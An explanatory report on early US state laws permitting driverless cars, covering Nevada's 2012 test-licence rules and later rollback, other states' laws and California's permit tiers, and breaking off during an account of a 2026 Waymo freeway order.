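# Early Laws Permitting Driverless Cars and Their Effects on Safety Practice

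## What is an enabling statute, and did driverless cars need one?

A driverless car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a person. Google was already running prototypes on ordinary California roads in 2010, and in 2011 Nevada became the first US state to pass a law on driverless cars. By February 2026, 43 states had enacted legislation on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), and Germany and several other countries had laws of their own. Many of these laws let companies test the cars on public roads, and later carry passengers in them, if the companies meet certain conditions. Legislators now face a similar decision about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and they can draw on about fifteen years of experience with the car laws.

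An enabling statute expressly permits an activity that was barred or whose legality was unclear, usually on conditions. For driverless cars, such a statute has four parts.

- Permission. The statute names the activity and who may carry it out: testing with an employee at the wheel, testing with the seat empty, or selling rides to the public.
- Entry conditions. These are the things a company must show, buy or promise before its first trip. Before Google got Nevada's first test licence in May 2012, for example, it had to prove more than 10,000 miles of earlier testing, as the director of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Government Technology, in *Google's Autonomous Cars*.
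- Duties to report. The company has to tell the regulator about such things as crashes, failures or mileage.
- Power to withdraw permission. California used this power when it suspended one company's driverless taxis after a series of safety concerns, an episode that The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* mentions.

The parts depend on each other. A company can easily neglect a reporting duty that carries no penalty, and the usual penalty is loss of the permit. But losing a permit only matters if driving without one is unlawful, so a permit law nearly always prohibits that as well. Once the law takes effect, a company that could have argued that it was free to test has to apply for a permit. Whether the statute helps or burdens that company depends on what the law was before.

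### Levels, domains and test drivers

A legislature that permits driverless cars also has to define them, and the first attempt was poor. Nevada's bill defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS to drive itself, and artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine mimic human behaviour. The law scholar Ryan Calo, in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (2011), called the definition unclear and even circular. Read literally, the bill might have required the state to test and certify a Lexus that could park itself.

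Engineers later supplied better terms. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering society SAE International first issued in January 2014, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human | A blind spot warning |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, with help on steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead |
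| 2 | Partial driving automation | The human, with help on both | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control working together |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, but the human must take over when prompted | A "traffic jam chauffeur" that handles slow queues |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set limits | A robotaxi in Phoenix |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, everywhere | None on the market |

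The most important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. According to the plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person who has to pay attention is still driving, however much the car helps. From Level 3 up, the equipment is an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task for a sustained period. The sensors and computers that drive a Waymo taxi are an ADS. A statute that covers only ADSs excludes every Level 2 system, even a very capable one.

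The automation level describes the feature in use, so one car can move between levels in a single journey. The level depends on how the feature is designed, not on what the person in the seat does. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the driver's role, despite neglecting it.

Below Level 5, an ADS works only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. That domain might be freeway traffic jams or a single neighbourhood in good weather. A test driver is a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the ADS and takes over when needed. Google used test drivers from early on. Its project leader, Sebastian Thrun, wrote in October 2010 that a backup driver always sat behind the wheel, according to AP's *Google tests cars that can steer without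 drivers* (2010).

### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driver

Under American road safety law, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, and the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, and set insurance and inspection rules. NHTSA still presents the split this way in a slide in Balk (2026), *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities*, which has a federal column for vehicle safety and a state column for drivers and operations.

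Vehicles are self-certified, so a new model does not need federal approval before it goes on sale. Under *49 USC 30115*, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the standards in force and attaches a label saying so. Another section of the U.S. Code forbids the sale of a vehicle without that certification. NHTSA checks vehicles later by running its own compliance tests or investigating defects, and it requires a recall if necessary. The agency has confirmed in a notice that manufacturers do not have to build cars so that it can run those tests on them. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes the standards as "largely self-administered" and the recall power as limited and reactive.

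Neither federal nor state rules tested how well a computer drives. The federal standards cover equipment, and the states had driving tests only for people. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. The proposal kept the stopping-distance test but treated whether the car brakes at the right moment as a separate matter of ADS performance, according to the law firm Covington's review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The standards do not require a steering wheel, though some refer to one indirectly, as NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, explained in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). So a company that adds an ADS to a car with conventional controls can meet every federal standard without passing a driving test, and most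 Level 4 operators have kept those controls. A company that wants to remove them has generally needed an exemption. NHTSA gave one to the robotaxi company Zoox in July 2026, for 2,500 vehicles over two years, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

The state statutes addressed that gap, and federal law left room for them. The vehicle safety act has an express preemption clause, meaning one that displaces certain state laws. Where a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. No federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so the clause has had little state law to displace.

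That may not last. NHTSA has started work on "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, and Morrison wants the rules finished before President Trump's term ends. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would override state and local bans on deploying automated passenger cars, but the Eno Center thinks it is unlikely to advance in the current session. State highway officials accept federal control over vehicle design and performance but want states and cities to keep primary authority over the rules of the road, according to the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*.

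### Type approval and the treaty driver

European countries use type approval, in which government-approved bodies test a vehicle model and an authority must approve it before anyone may sell or use it. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers and so has an interest in the matter, calls the European method "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but verify". It says many manufacturers find the American system harder to satisfy because the regulator can test any new car it chooses. The engineer David Twohig (2025), in *Homologation*, likens self-certification, the American method, to drunk driving in which the drinker judges whether he is sober enough to drive.

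For a new technology, the important difference between the American and European systems is how they treat features that no rule covers. An American manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet existing standards, and can still sell a vehicle with a function that no standard mentions. A European manufacturer needs approval from an authority, which has no ordinary way to approve a computer driver if there is no rule for one.

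Treaty law was a second obstacle. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it. Germany, a party to the convention, dealt with driverless operation through a statute that requires, among other things, a technical supervisor who monitors the vehicle remotely and can deactivate it or approve manoeuvres. The United States never joined the Vienna convention. But it is a party to the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which contains similar provisions (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2012).

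The two systems may be moving closer together. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations working party approved a global technical regulation for ADS-equipped vehicles, with American and EU support. The regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA turns it into its own rule, a process Covington describes as lengthy and uncertain.

### Was automated driving already legal?

When Google disclosed its project in October 2010, its cars had driven 140,000 miles in California, including on Lombard Street in San Francisco, Hollywood Boulevard and the Pacific Coast Highway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010). No California statute authorised this, and the state had no licence for Google to apply for. Many writers assumed the cars were therefore illegal, and an opinion article in the New York Times said they were illegal in all fifty states.

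Calo took the opposite view in 2011. He wrote that a car that drives itself ought to be lawful unless a law says otherwise, and that the Nevada bill would "remove any doubt" in that state. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith then examined the law in a 100-page study. His summary of it, *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2013), reported that he had found no law that categorically prohibits automated driving. The law-review version, published under the same title (Smith, 2014), starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited and then looks for a prohibition in three places.

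The Geneva convention was the most awkward of these, because it ranks as federal law and no state can repeal it. It requires a driver who is "at all times … able to control" the vehicle. Smith argued that a person who can start the car, stop it and intervene at any point meets this requirement. He also argued that even a car with nobody behind the wheel would probably comply, provided it drove at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human would. This second argument is less secure, because the treaty defines a driver as "any person who drives a vehicle", and a court would have to accept a company or a computer as the driver.

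According to the abstract that Lawfare carried, Smith found only one possible conflict between NHTSA's standards and automated driving, a rule on emergency flashers. He concluded that state vehicle codes probably do not prohibit automated driving but may complicate it. New York required a driver to keep one hand on the steering wheel, though not to steer with it. The District of Columbia required drivers to give driving their full time and attention. A person who broke no traffic rule could still be negligent in a civil suit.

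The argument is convincing for Google's cars, which had a trained employee in the driver's seat. Smith's "probably" leaves a good deal of doubt about an empty car, and he acknowledged this. He told a reporter that the matter comes down to "interpretation or enforcement discretion", in remarks that appear in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*. A state that favours the technology may well conclude that its law already allows it, while a resistant state will likely conclude that it does not.

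In some places, a company does need a statute to run driverless cars. As of summer 2026, automated cars could not operate in Washington, DC without a driver. At a council hearing that July, industry representatives supported a bill to create permits but objected to its cap on vehicles and its tax on miles driven.

### What a statute is worth

If Smith was right, the first three states to legislate, Nevada, Florida and California, had mainly regulated automated driving rather than legalised it. In 2013 Nevada required special registration of both the vehicle and its operator, while Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither.

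Companies still had reasons to want such a law. As Smith observed, "definitely legal" sounds very different from "probably legal", and the difference matters greatly to a firm about to spend years building a fleet that a hostile official could try to stop. A statute also lends the technology some legitimacy, since a legislature has considered it and voted to allow it. And it names a regulator, so the company knows whom to ask. Companies were still seeking settled rules in February 2026, when, according to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo and Tesla urged Congress to set federal safety standards and Tesla's head of vehicle engineering complained about the uncertainty that differing state rules create.

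The risk for a company is getting the wrong rules. Smith himself came to doubt that special frameworks were worth having. In comments quoted in Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, he said they make the rules more onerous and "are probably looking at the wrong things regardless".

In a state without an enabling statute, a person injured by a test car can sue, the police can enforce traffic law, and NHTSA can investigate and require a recall. All of this happens after something has gone wrong, and an NHTSA investigation generally takes between 4 and 18 months. An enabling statute can give the public more protection by requiring a check before the first trip and regular reports on what happens on the road, and by letting a state official halt one company's cars.

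How much of this the public receives depends on what the regulator asks for. Bruce Breslow, the director who issued Nevada's first test licence, recalled expecting rules as thick as "the Manhattan telephone book" because so many parties were contributing. He said the biggest challenge was to protect the public while leaving the technology room to evolve.

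## What did Nevada require, and what did other states keep?

### A law that Google asked for

Nevada's law began as a lobbying project. In January 2011, at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, the lobbyist and former state legislator David Goldwater talked to Anthony Levandowski, one of the leaders of Google's car project. Goldwater advised Google to start in Nevada, which tends to regulate lightly, before trying California, where the politics were rougher, according to the AP report *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014). Google hired him. The company was in a hurry because if lawmakers first took up the subject after a bad accident, they could set the technology back by years.

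Google backed two bills, one providing for licensing and testing and the other letting people text behind the wheel while the car drove itself, as ABA Journal's *Google Lobbies Nevada for Laws to Allow Self-Driving Cars* reported. The governor and other officials took test rides and were enthusiastic. The main bill, Assembly Bill 511, moved too quickly for carmakers, its most likely opponents, to change it. It passed the Assembly 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1, and became law on 17 June 2011, according to LegiScan's *NV AB511* (2011). The texting exemption passed separately. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, warned that the regulations could take a long time, since Japan had been promising standards for personal robots for years without releasing any.

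The statute contained very little besides an instruction to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write those regulations. According to the text reproduced in *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law* (Blackman, 2012), the DMV had to set minimum safety standards, provide for testing, restrict testing to specified areas, and add whatever else it thought necessary. It also had to create a driver's licence endorsement for people who used the cars.

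The DMV had about six months to write the rules and no experience with the technology. Breslow, its director, shelved other projects to pay for the work. David Estrada, a Google lawyer, travelled from San Francisco to the drafting meetings, and Breslow credited him with making the rules far shorter and less onerous. Smith told the AP that "it wasn't always clear who was leading" and described one session in which Google, rather than the DMV, answered the car industry's suggestions.

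Groups other than Google also shaped the rules. Police and insurers asked for a crash recorder and got one. Some carmakers wanted an exemption for any vehicle that met federal safety standards, but the DMV refused because no federal standard covered automated driving. Few people outside these groups took part. Fifteen people attended the DMV's public workshop in December 2011, twelve came to the hearing in February, and one private citizen sent written comments.

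AB 511 required the Nevada DMV to set minimum safety standards, but the department admitted in the statement attached to its *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) that it lacked the expertise to write technical ones. It settled for administrative rules about experience, money, staffing and equipment.

### What a company needed for a test licence

The regulation took effect on 1 March 2012. Every applicant, like Google, had to prove that its fleet had driven a combined 10,000 miles in autonomous mode. Applicants also had to show that their cars had driven in varied weather, on different types of road, and by day and night. The DMV expected companies to do this driving in another state or at a test facility.

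The mileage requirement was a weak measure of safety because it set no limit on how often a person had taken control of the car or how many crashes had happened. It suited Google, which had already driven the required miles in California. A newcomer had to drive them on a test track or in a state with no such rule.

The applicant then posted a bond or cash deposit. Nevada DMV's *Agency Draft of Proposed Regulation R084-11* (2011) proposed a flat $1 million, but the final text set the amount by fleet size: $1 million for up to five cars, $2 million for six to ten, and $3 million for more than ten. Google reportedly planned to test eight cars, which would have required $2 million. The application fee was $100.

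A company had to demonstrate its technology to the DMV and get its approval, which was the closest thing to a driving test. The company also proposed test areas and had to convince the DMV that its cars could handle the conditions there. A certificate kept in the car listed the approved areas, and police could ask to see it. Permits often carried further limits, such as a ban on driving on highways or in fog, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry*. In effect, officials were approving an operational design domain for each company before the term appeared in Nevada law.

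Two people had to be in the car during every test, unless the DMV agreed otherwise beforehand. Both needed training in the system's abilities and limits and had to watch for faults. One of them had to sit where he or she could take full control of the steering, throttle and brakes.

Each car needed a device that stored the system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This device had to be separate from the federally regulated event data recorder. The DMV cleared this requirement with NHTSA after carmakers complained of a conflict. The company had to keep the data for three years but did not have to send them to the state automatically.

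A company had to tell the DMV within 10 business days about any accident during testing, however minor, and any traffic citation, and enclose a copy of any accident report or citation. It did not have to report regular figures on mileage or on failures that ended without a crash. If the department had reasonable cause to think a company's technology was unsafe, it could suspend or revoke the licence, and it could order a temporary suspension of up to 30 days before any hearing.

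Test cars carried red licence plates with an infinity symbol. The regulation refers to them only as temporary plates, at $12 a set. Automotive Fleet reported that the symbol was Breslow's idea and that he intended to use green plates for cars sold to the public. The DMV announced Google's licence on 7 May 2012. By late 2015 it had licensed four other companies and was considering two more applications.

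### Certification for cars on sale

The regulation covered sales of driverless cars, although nobody was selling one in 2012. A dealer could offer an autonomous vehicle for sale only if the vehicle had a certificate of compliance. The certificate could come from the manufacturer or from a private "autonomous technology certification facility" that the DMV had licensed. To get that licence, a facility had to pay $300, post a $500,000 bond and provide proof of its expertise.

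To be certified, a car needed the crash recorder, a switch to turn the system on and off, an indicator showing when the system was driving, and an alert for failures. It also had to be able to obey traffic law. If the system failed when nobody was in the car, or when the operator could not take over, the car had to move out of traffic and stop by itself. A certificate could state that a car was able to run with no operator inside, so Nevada's first rules already allowed an empty car on paper. Whoever engaged the system counted as the driver, wherever they were, and needed the new $5 licence endorsement.

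A manufacturer that could certify its own cars had little reason to pay a certification facility to do it. The facilities would mainly have served people who converted ordinary cars, and the regulation let the facilities certify used vehicles for that purpose.

It is unknown whether any facility ever certified a car. The licensing rules remain in force in the Nevada Administrative Code's *Chapter 482A*, but the same chapter makes facility licensing records confidential. The Nevada DMV's February 2026 presentation, *Autonomous Vehicles*, describes certification by manufacturers and developers and does not mention facilities. Facilities have probably played little or no part in certification.

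### How Nevada dismantled its own rules

The first amendment came from the carmakers who had been too late to influence AB 511. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers asked for language similar to that in Florida's and California's newer laws, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013). The Alliance wanted a $5 million bond instead of the DMV's $1 million. Its representative Alfredo Alonso said the point was to stop laypeople from building autonomous cars in their garages. The Alliance also wanted to protect an original manufacturer from liability for defects that a third party introduced by converting its car.

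Senate Bill 313 gave the carmakers most of this and passed 20 to 0 in the Senate and 39 to 1 in the Assembly. A company now needed $5 million in insurance or other security before testing. The bill also wrote into statute several of the DMV's equipment rules and the requirement for a human operator in a test car. It left in place the DMV's duties to set minimum safety standards and restrict testing to approved areas (Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 482A.100*, 2013).

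Those duties lasted until 2017. By then, state officials believed other states had overtaken Nevada. Steven Hill, who ran the governor's economic development office, told an Assembly committee that a new bill would "reestablish Nevada as a leader", according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2017). Lake Tahoe News (2017) reported that General Motors, the Alliance, and a coalition that included Waymo, Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volvo supported the bill. It passed the Senate with no votes against.

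The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) let a Level 4 or 5 car run with nobody inside if it could reach a "minimal risk condition" (a reasonably safe state, such as a full stop) after a failure. It removed the DMV's duties to set safety standards and restrict test areas, and it abolished the licence endorsement. The DMV could still write regulations, but they could not add requirements for testing or operation, and new ones could not take effect for at least 180 days. Cities and counties could not tax the cars or set their own requirements.

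So the legislature removed the 2012 conditions and stopped the regulator from restoring them. The current code sets no mileage threshold and does not require approved test areas, a two-person crew, a demonstration to officials or a 30-second crash recorder. A company certifies that its car meets the statute, shows $5 million in security, and collects its red plates. The DMV states that it does not test or certify vehicles before companies begin testing them.

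AB 69 added some enforcement. It made crash reporting a statutory requirement, with fines of up to $2,500 for violations, and made it a crime to knowingly falsify a document. Companies that carry paying passengers also need a separate permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority, under rules modelled on those for Uber and Lyft.

The duty to report crashes is narrower than the one it replaced, covering only crashes during testing that injure someone or cause more than $750 of damage. Since 2018 the DMV has also had to keep documents about testing and operation confidential unless the company consents or a court orders disclosure. Once a company has certified a car for ordinary operation, the DMV requires no bond and no crash reports for it. Companies therefore have to report more to the DMV about a car with a test driver on board than about an empty one in regular service, which is hard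 to justify on safety grounds.

The 2012 regulation listed grounds for suspending a tester's licence. The current chapter lists grounds for suspending a certification facility, but none for suspending a company that tests cars. A state working group met for the first time in January 2026 to examine traffic safety in the programme and clarify everyone's responsibilities.

### Florida, Michigan and Texas

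Florida passed its law, House Bill 1207, in April 2012, ten months after Nevada. The bill included a finding that the state did not prohibit or specifically regulate automated driving, which is close to Smith's conclusion about the whole country. The legislature saw no need for a test licence, so a company could begin testing once it had filed proof of $5 million in insurance and put a person in the car who could intervene.

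Michigan's 2013 law was stricter in one respect, because it banned automated driving on public roads except for testing. A package of laws in December 2016 lifted this ban, removed the need for a person in the car, and allowed robotaxi networks, but only for vehicle manufacturers. A technology company could qualify as a manufacturer if, among other things, its cars had driven a million miles on public roads with a test driver.

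Texas passed its first law on automated vehicles in 2017. Senate Bill 2205 set a few conditions for all such vehicles and barred cities from adding more, but it required no permit. In 2025, Senate Bill 2807 required companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to get authorisation from the Texas DMV, under rules that followed in 2026.

| Law | Who approves | What the company must show | What it must report | Who can stop it |
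|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2012 rules | State DMV | 10,000 miles, a bond, a demonstration, fitness for each test area | Every accident and citation in testing | State DMV |
| Florida, 2012 | Nobody | $5 million in cover; a person in the car during tests | What any driver must report | Police, courts and NHTSA, as for any car |
| Michigan, 2013 | Nobody | Insurance; a person in the car who can take control at once | What any driver must report | As for any car |
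| Michigan, 2016 | Nobody; the manufacturer certifies that its robotaxi fleet is eligible | Insurance; ability to obey traffic law; a crash recorder for the fleet | Periodic summaries of fleet incidents | As for any car |
| Texas, 2017 | Nobody | Ordinary insurance and registration; a recording device; ability to obey traffic law | What any driver must report | As for any car |
| Texas, 2025, with 2026 rules | State DMV, for commercial driverless use | A signed statement covering the 2017 conditions and a safe stop after failure; a plan for emergency services | What any driver must report | State DMV can suspend, restrict or revoke |

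### Did other states copy Nevada?

In early 2012 the Nevada DMV predicted that Nevada would "continue to be a template for many States" and pointed to new bills in Florida and Hawaii. Goldwater told the 2013 hearing that Nevada's statute had led several other states to pass laws.

This partly explains why legislatures acted. Alex Padilla, the state senator behind California's 2012 law, said Nevada's example helped him persuade colleagues, who did not want a flagship company to move jobs out of the state. Yet many states did something quite different. In *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles*, Stinnesbeck (2017) counted 21 states and the District of Columbia with laws on automated vehicles and found that the laws varied widely. Some states had only commissioned a study. Five governors, including Arizona's, had acted by executive order.

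The claim is much weaker for the conditions themselves. Florida's bills appeared on 4 January 2012, a month before Nevada finished its regulation, so their drafters could not have worked from the final text. Breslow himself advised other states against simply cutting and pasting. By 2013 Nevada was also copying other states, taking its $5 million figure from Florida and California.

One detailed condition, the crash recorder clause, clearly spread to other states. California's statute repeats it almost word for word, including the 30-second and three-year periods, and Michigan and Texas later adopted looser versions. Nevada, which wrote the clause, no longer has it. The on/off switch, the indicator and the failure alert also appear in several states' laws, though Florida's law may have influenced those as much as Nevada's did.

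The statutes of Florida, Michigan and Texas did not include Nevada's requirements for approved test areas, two-person crews or a demonstration to officials. Of the three, only Michigan has anything like the 10,000-mile threshold, a loosely similar requirement in its route for technology companies. These Nevada conditions all took staff time or money. Someone at the DMV had to read the mileage evidence, ride in the car and decide whether it could handle a particular road, and a second trained employee is expensive for the company. The conditions that lasted, such as proof of insurance and a signed certificate, require only filing a document.

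Industry preference is the other likely reason. Carmakers and technology companies lobbied in one state after another, and they could cite each relaxed law as a reason for the next state to relax its own. Nevada's officials made the same argument in 2017, when they gave the committee a chart of the leading states to show how far Nevada had fallen behind.

Texas has since tightened its rules somewhat. Its 2025 law restored a state official's power to halt a company's driverless vehicles, which the 2017 law had not provided. But the evidence a company submits for authorisation still consists mostly of its own statements.

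## How did California's permits work?

California kept the kind of official check that Nevada abandoned. Since 2014, a company has needed a permit from the state's DMV before testing on public roads. It needs further permits to remove the driver and to open the service to the public. In April 2026, the DMV made all of these permits harder to get.

### Senate Bill 1298 and the first rules

Alex Padilla introduced Senate Bill 1298 in February 2012, and legislators amended it six times before passing it in August, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012). The Senate approved the final version 33 to 0, and the governor signed it on 25 September, according to the Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012).

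The law let a company test an autonomous vehicle on public roads if a properly licensed driver operated it. It prohibited any other use until the DMV had approved the company's application. *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (California Legislature, 2024) still describes the basic scheme in those terms.

The statute, reproduced on LegiScan, left most of the detail to the DMV. The department could make rules on the total number of vehicles deployed, licences for their operators, and the suspension or revocation of approval. It had to hold public hearings before adopting any rule for cars with no driver inside. It also had to approve an application once the company had supplied all the information and completed the necessary testing. The DMV could therefore ask for a lot of evidence, but it could not reject a company that met the conditions just because robotaxis were unpopular.

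The testing rules took effect in September 2014. They prohibited anyone from operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road except as the statute and the rules allowed, according to the text that Autoblog (2014) reprinted. A company needed $5 million in insurance or other security and a trained test driver in the driver's seat. It had to report crashes and, once a year, its disengagements, the occasions when a human took over from the system.

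The statute required the DMV to finish its rules for public use by January 2015. The department missed that date by more than three years, and until April 2018 California had no permit for a car with an empty driver's seat. The 2018 rules created two, one for driverless testing and one for deployment (offering the vehicles, or rides in them, to the public). A driverless test car needed a communication link to a remote operator in place of a test driver. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) defined a remote operator as a person who could talk to the passengers and might also be able to drive the car or bring it to a safe stop.

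### One company on the ladder

Google's car project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, has held permits at every stage of California's process. It received one of the first permits for testing with a driver in September 2014. In October 2018, Waymo became the first company with a permit for driverless testing. The DMV gave it a deployment permit in September 2021, at first only for cars with a safety driver.

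To run a taxi service, Waymo also needed permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire. The commission's pilot permits let a company give free rides, and its deployment permits let it charge. Each kind comes in two versions, one for rides with a driver and one for rides without. In early 2022 Waymo got permission to charge for rides with a safety driver, and that November it got permission to give free driverless rides. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire and transport officials objected, but the city had no permit of its own that it could withhold.

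Waymo took almost nine years to go from its first test permit to a full commercial service in one city. It is hard to say how much the permits delayed this, because for much of that time the cars were not ready to drive without help.

The DMV decides whether a vehicle may be on the road, and the commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change the commission's requirements, as Covington notes, so a robotaxi company still needs approval from both agencies.

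### What a company must show since April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules for every stage. It also opened the system to heavy vehicles (those over 10,000 pounds), which it had previously excluded. The main entry conditions are now as follows:

| Stage | Who is in the driver's seat | May the company charge? | Test miles needed first, light vehicles | Test miles needed first, heavy vehicles |
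|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | No | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | No | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | Yes, with the commission's permit for passengers | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver |

A light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless deployment, and a heavy one needs a million. Shuttles and other vehicles with a top speed of 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each stage. Under the earlier rules, companies reported how far they had tested but did not have to meet a minimum.

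The application covers more than mileage. According to the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must first test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the roads where it plans to drive. A test driver must have held a licence for three years, have no more than one violation point, and not have been at fault in a crash that injured anyone. Before removing the driver, the company must report the past year's system failures, collisions and hard braking. Every application, even one for testing with a driver, must now describe a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

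California's threshold of 50,000 miles is higher than Nevada's old one of 10,000, and it comes with a record of what went wrong during those miles. Its value depends on the applicant. For a start-up with a few cars, 50,000 miles is a lot of driving. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week across the country, so its fleet would cover that distance in less than a day even if the average ride were only a mile long. The threshold can expose a system that fails often, but it can't show that a system is safer than a person, because 50,000 miles reveal little about rare events such as deaths, which occur roughly once in 80 million miles of ordinary American driving.

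The company must also return to the DMV when it changes its operation. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that need approval in advance:

- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed;
- a new geographic area;
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
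- different days or hours of operation.

For any of these changes, the company has to update its safety case and complete 25,000 more test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy vehicle. Covington warns its clients to allow for the delay. Some of the burden looks misplaced because, if the rule is read literally, a robotaxi service needs as many new miles to start running on Sundays as to start using freeways.

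New driving software is not on the list, although an update can change how a car behaves far more than an extra day of service would. A company must certify that it will issue updates at least once a year or whenever safety requires them, but it needs approval only for an update that brings one of the seven changes. This is probably unavoidable, since a company may revise its software many times a year and may need to fix a fault quickly. As a result, though, the system on the road can differ a good deal from the one the DMV reviewed.

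### "Unreasonable risk"

Before approving deployment, the DMV must be satisfied from the company's testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of causing an accident, killing or injuring someone, or making an injury worse. The previous standard was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads".

The new wording is more realistic, because any large fleet will eventually be involved in a crash that hurts someone. Federal law uses similar language about vehicle safety. But as Covington points out, the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves at least two questions open. The first is whether to compare the system with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, or with a careful and sober one. The second is whether a good average is enough, since a fleet might have few crashes overall and still behave dangerously in one situation, such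 as around road works.

In practice, the DMV's staff decide whether to grant a permit. They may ask the company for more information and may consult outside experts on the safety case. If they refuse, the company can demand a hearing before the DMV's director or an employee the director appoints. Because the standard is vague and the first appeal stays inside the department, the DMV has a lot of discretion. That helps when nobody yet knows which measurements matter most, but it makes it harder for companies to predict what will satisfy the DMV and for the public to tell whether it treats applicants alike.

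### Powers after entry

Before 2026, California's DMV had few options when a permitted company's cars caused problems. An earlier edition of its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* had headings for refusing, suspending and revoking a permit, but none for restricting one. Officials could ask a company to change its operation voluntarily. If that failed, they mainly had to choose between tolerating the problem and suspending the permit. In October 2023, they suspended the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

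Suspending a permit takes all of a company's cars off the road, including those that work well in other conditions, and it can ruin the company. A regulator will therefore hesitate to suspend a permit for a fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

The 2026 rules add intermediate steps. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, where and how fast its cars drive, and whether they operate in certain weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also reduce the hours the cars operate or require the company to put a person back in the car. To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV decides whether that is enough.

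The DMV must normally give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". This term, unlike "unreasonable risk", is defined. It means an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of causing severe injury, or making one worse, before the DMV can finish investigating. The DMV may also suspend a deployment permit immediately if, for example, the company has misrepresented safety information. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime.

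To use these powers well, the DMV needs to know what the cars are doing. It can demand records, video and the software version involved in an incident, and a company that ignores the demand risks losing its permit. Since July 2026, the DMV has also received information from the police. When an empty car runs a red light, there is no driver to ticket, but an officer can now issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which lists the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's licence plate. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

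The regulation sets no fine for a notice. A notice's effect depends on whether the DMV follows up, perhaps by restricting a company that receives many notices for the same mistake.

### The order against Waymo

The most prominent use of the new powers so far came in November 2026. Waymo had begun offering freeway trips in Los Angeles a year earlier. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It resumed freeway rides in late July, after updating its software and making other changes.

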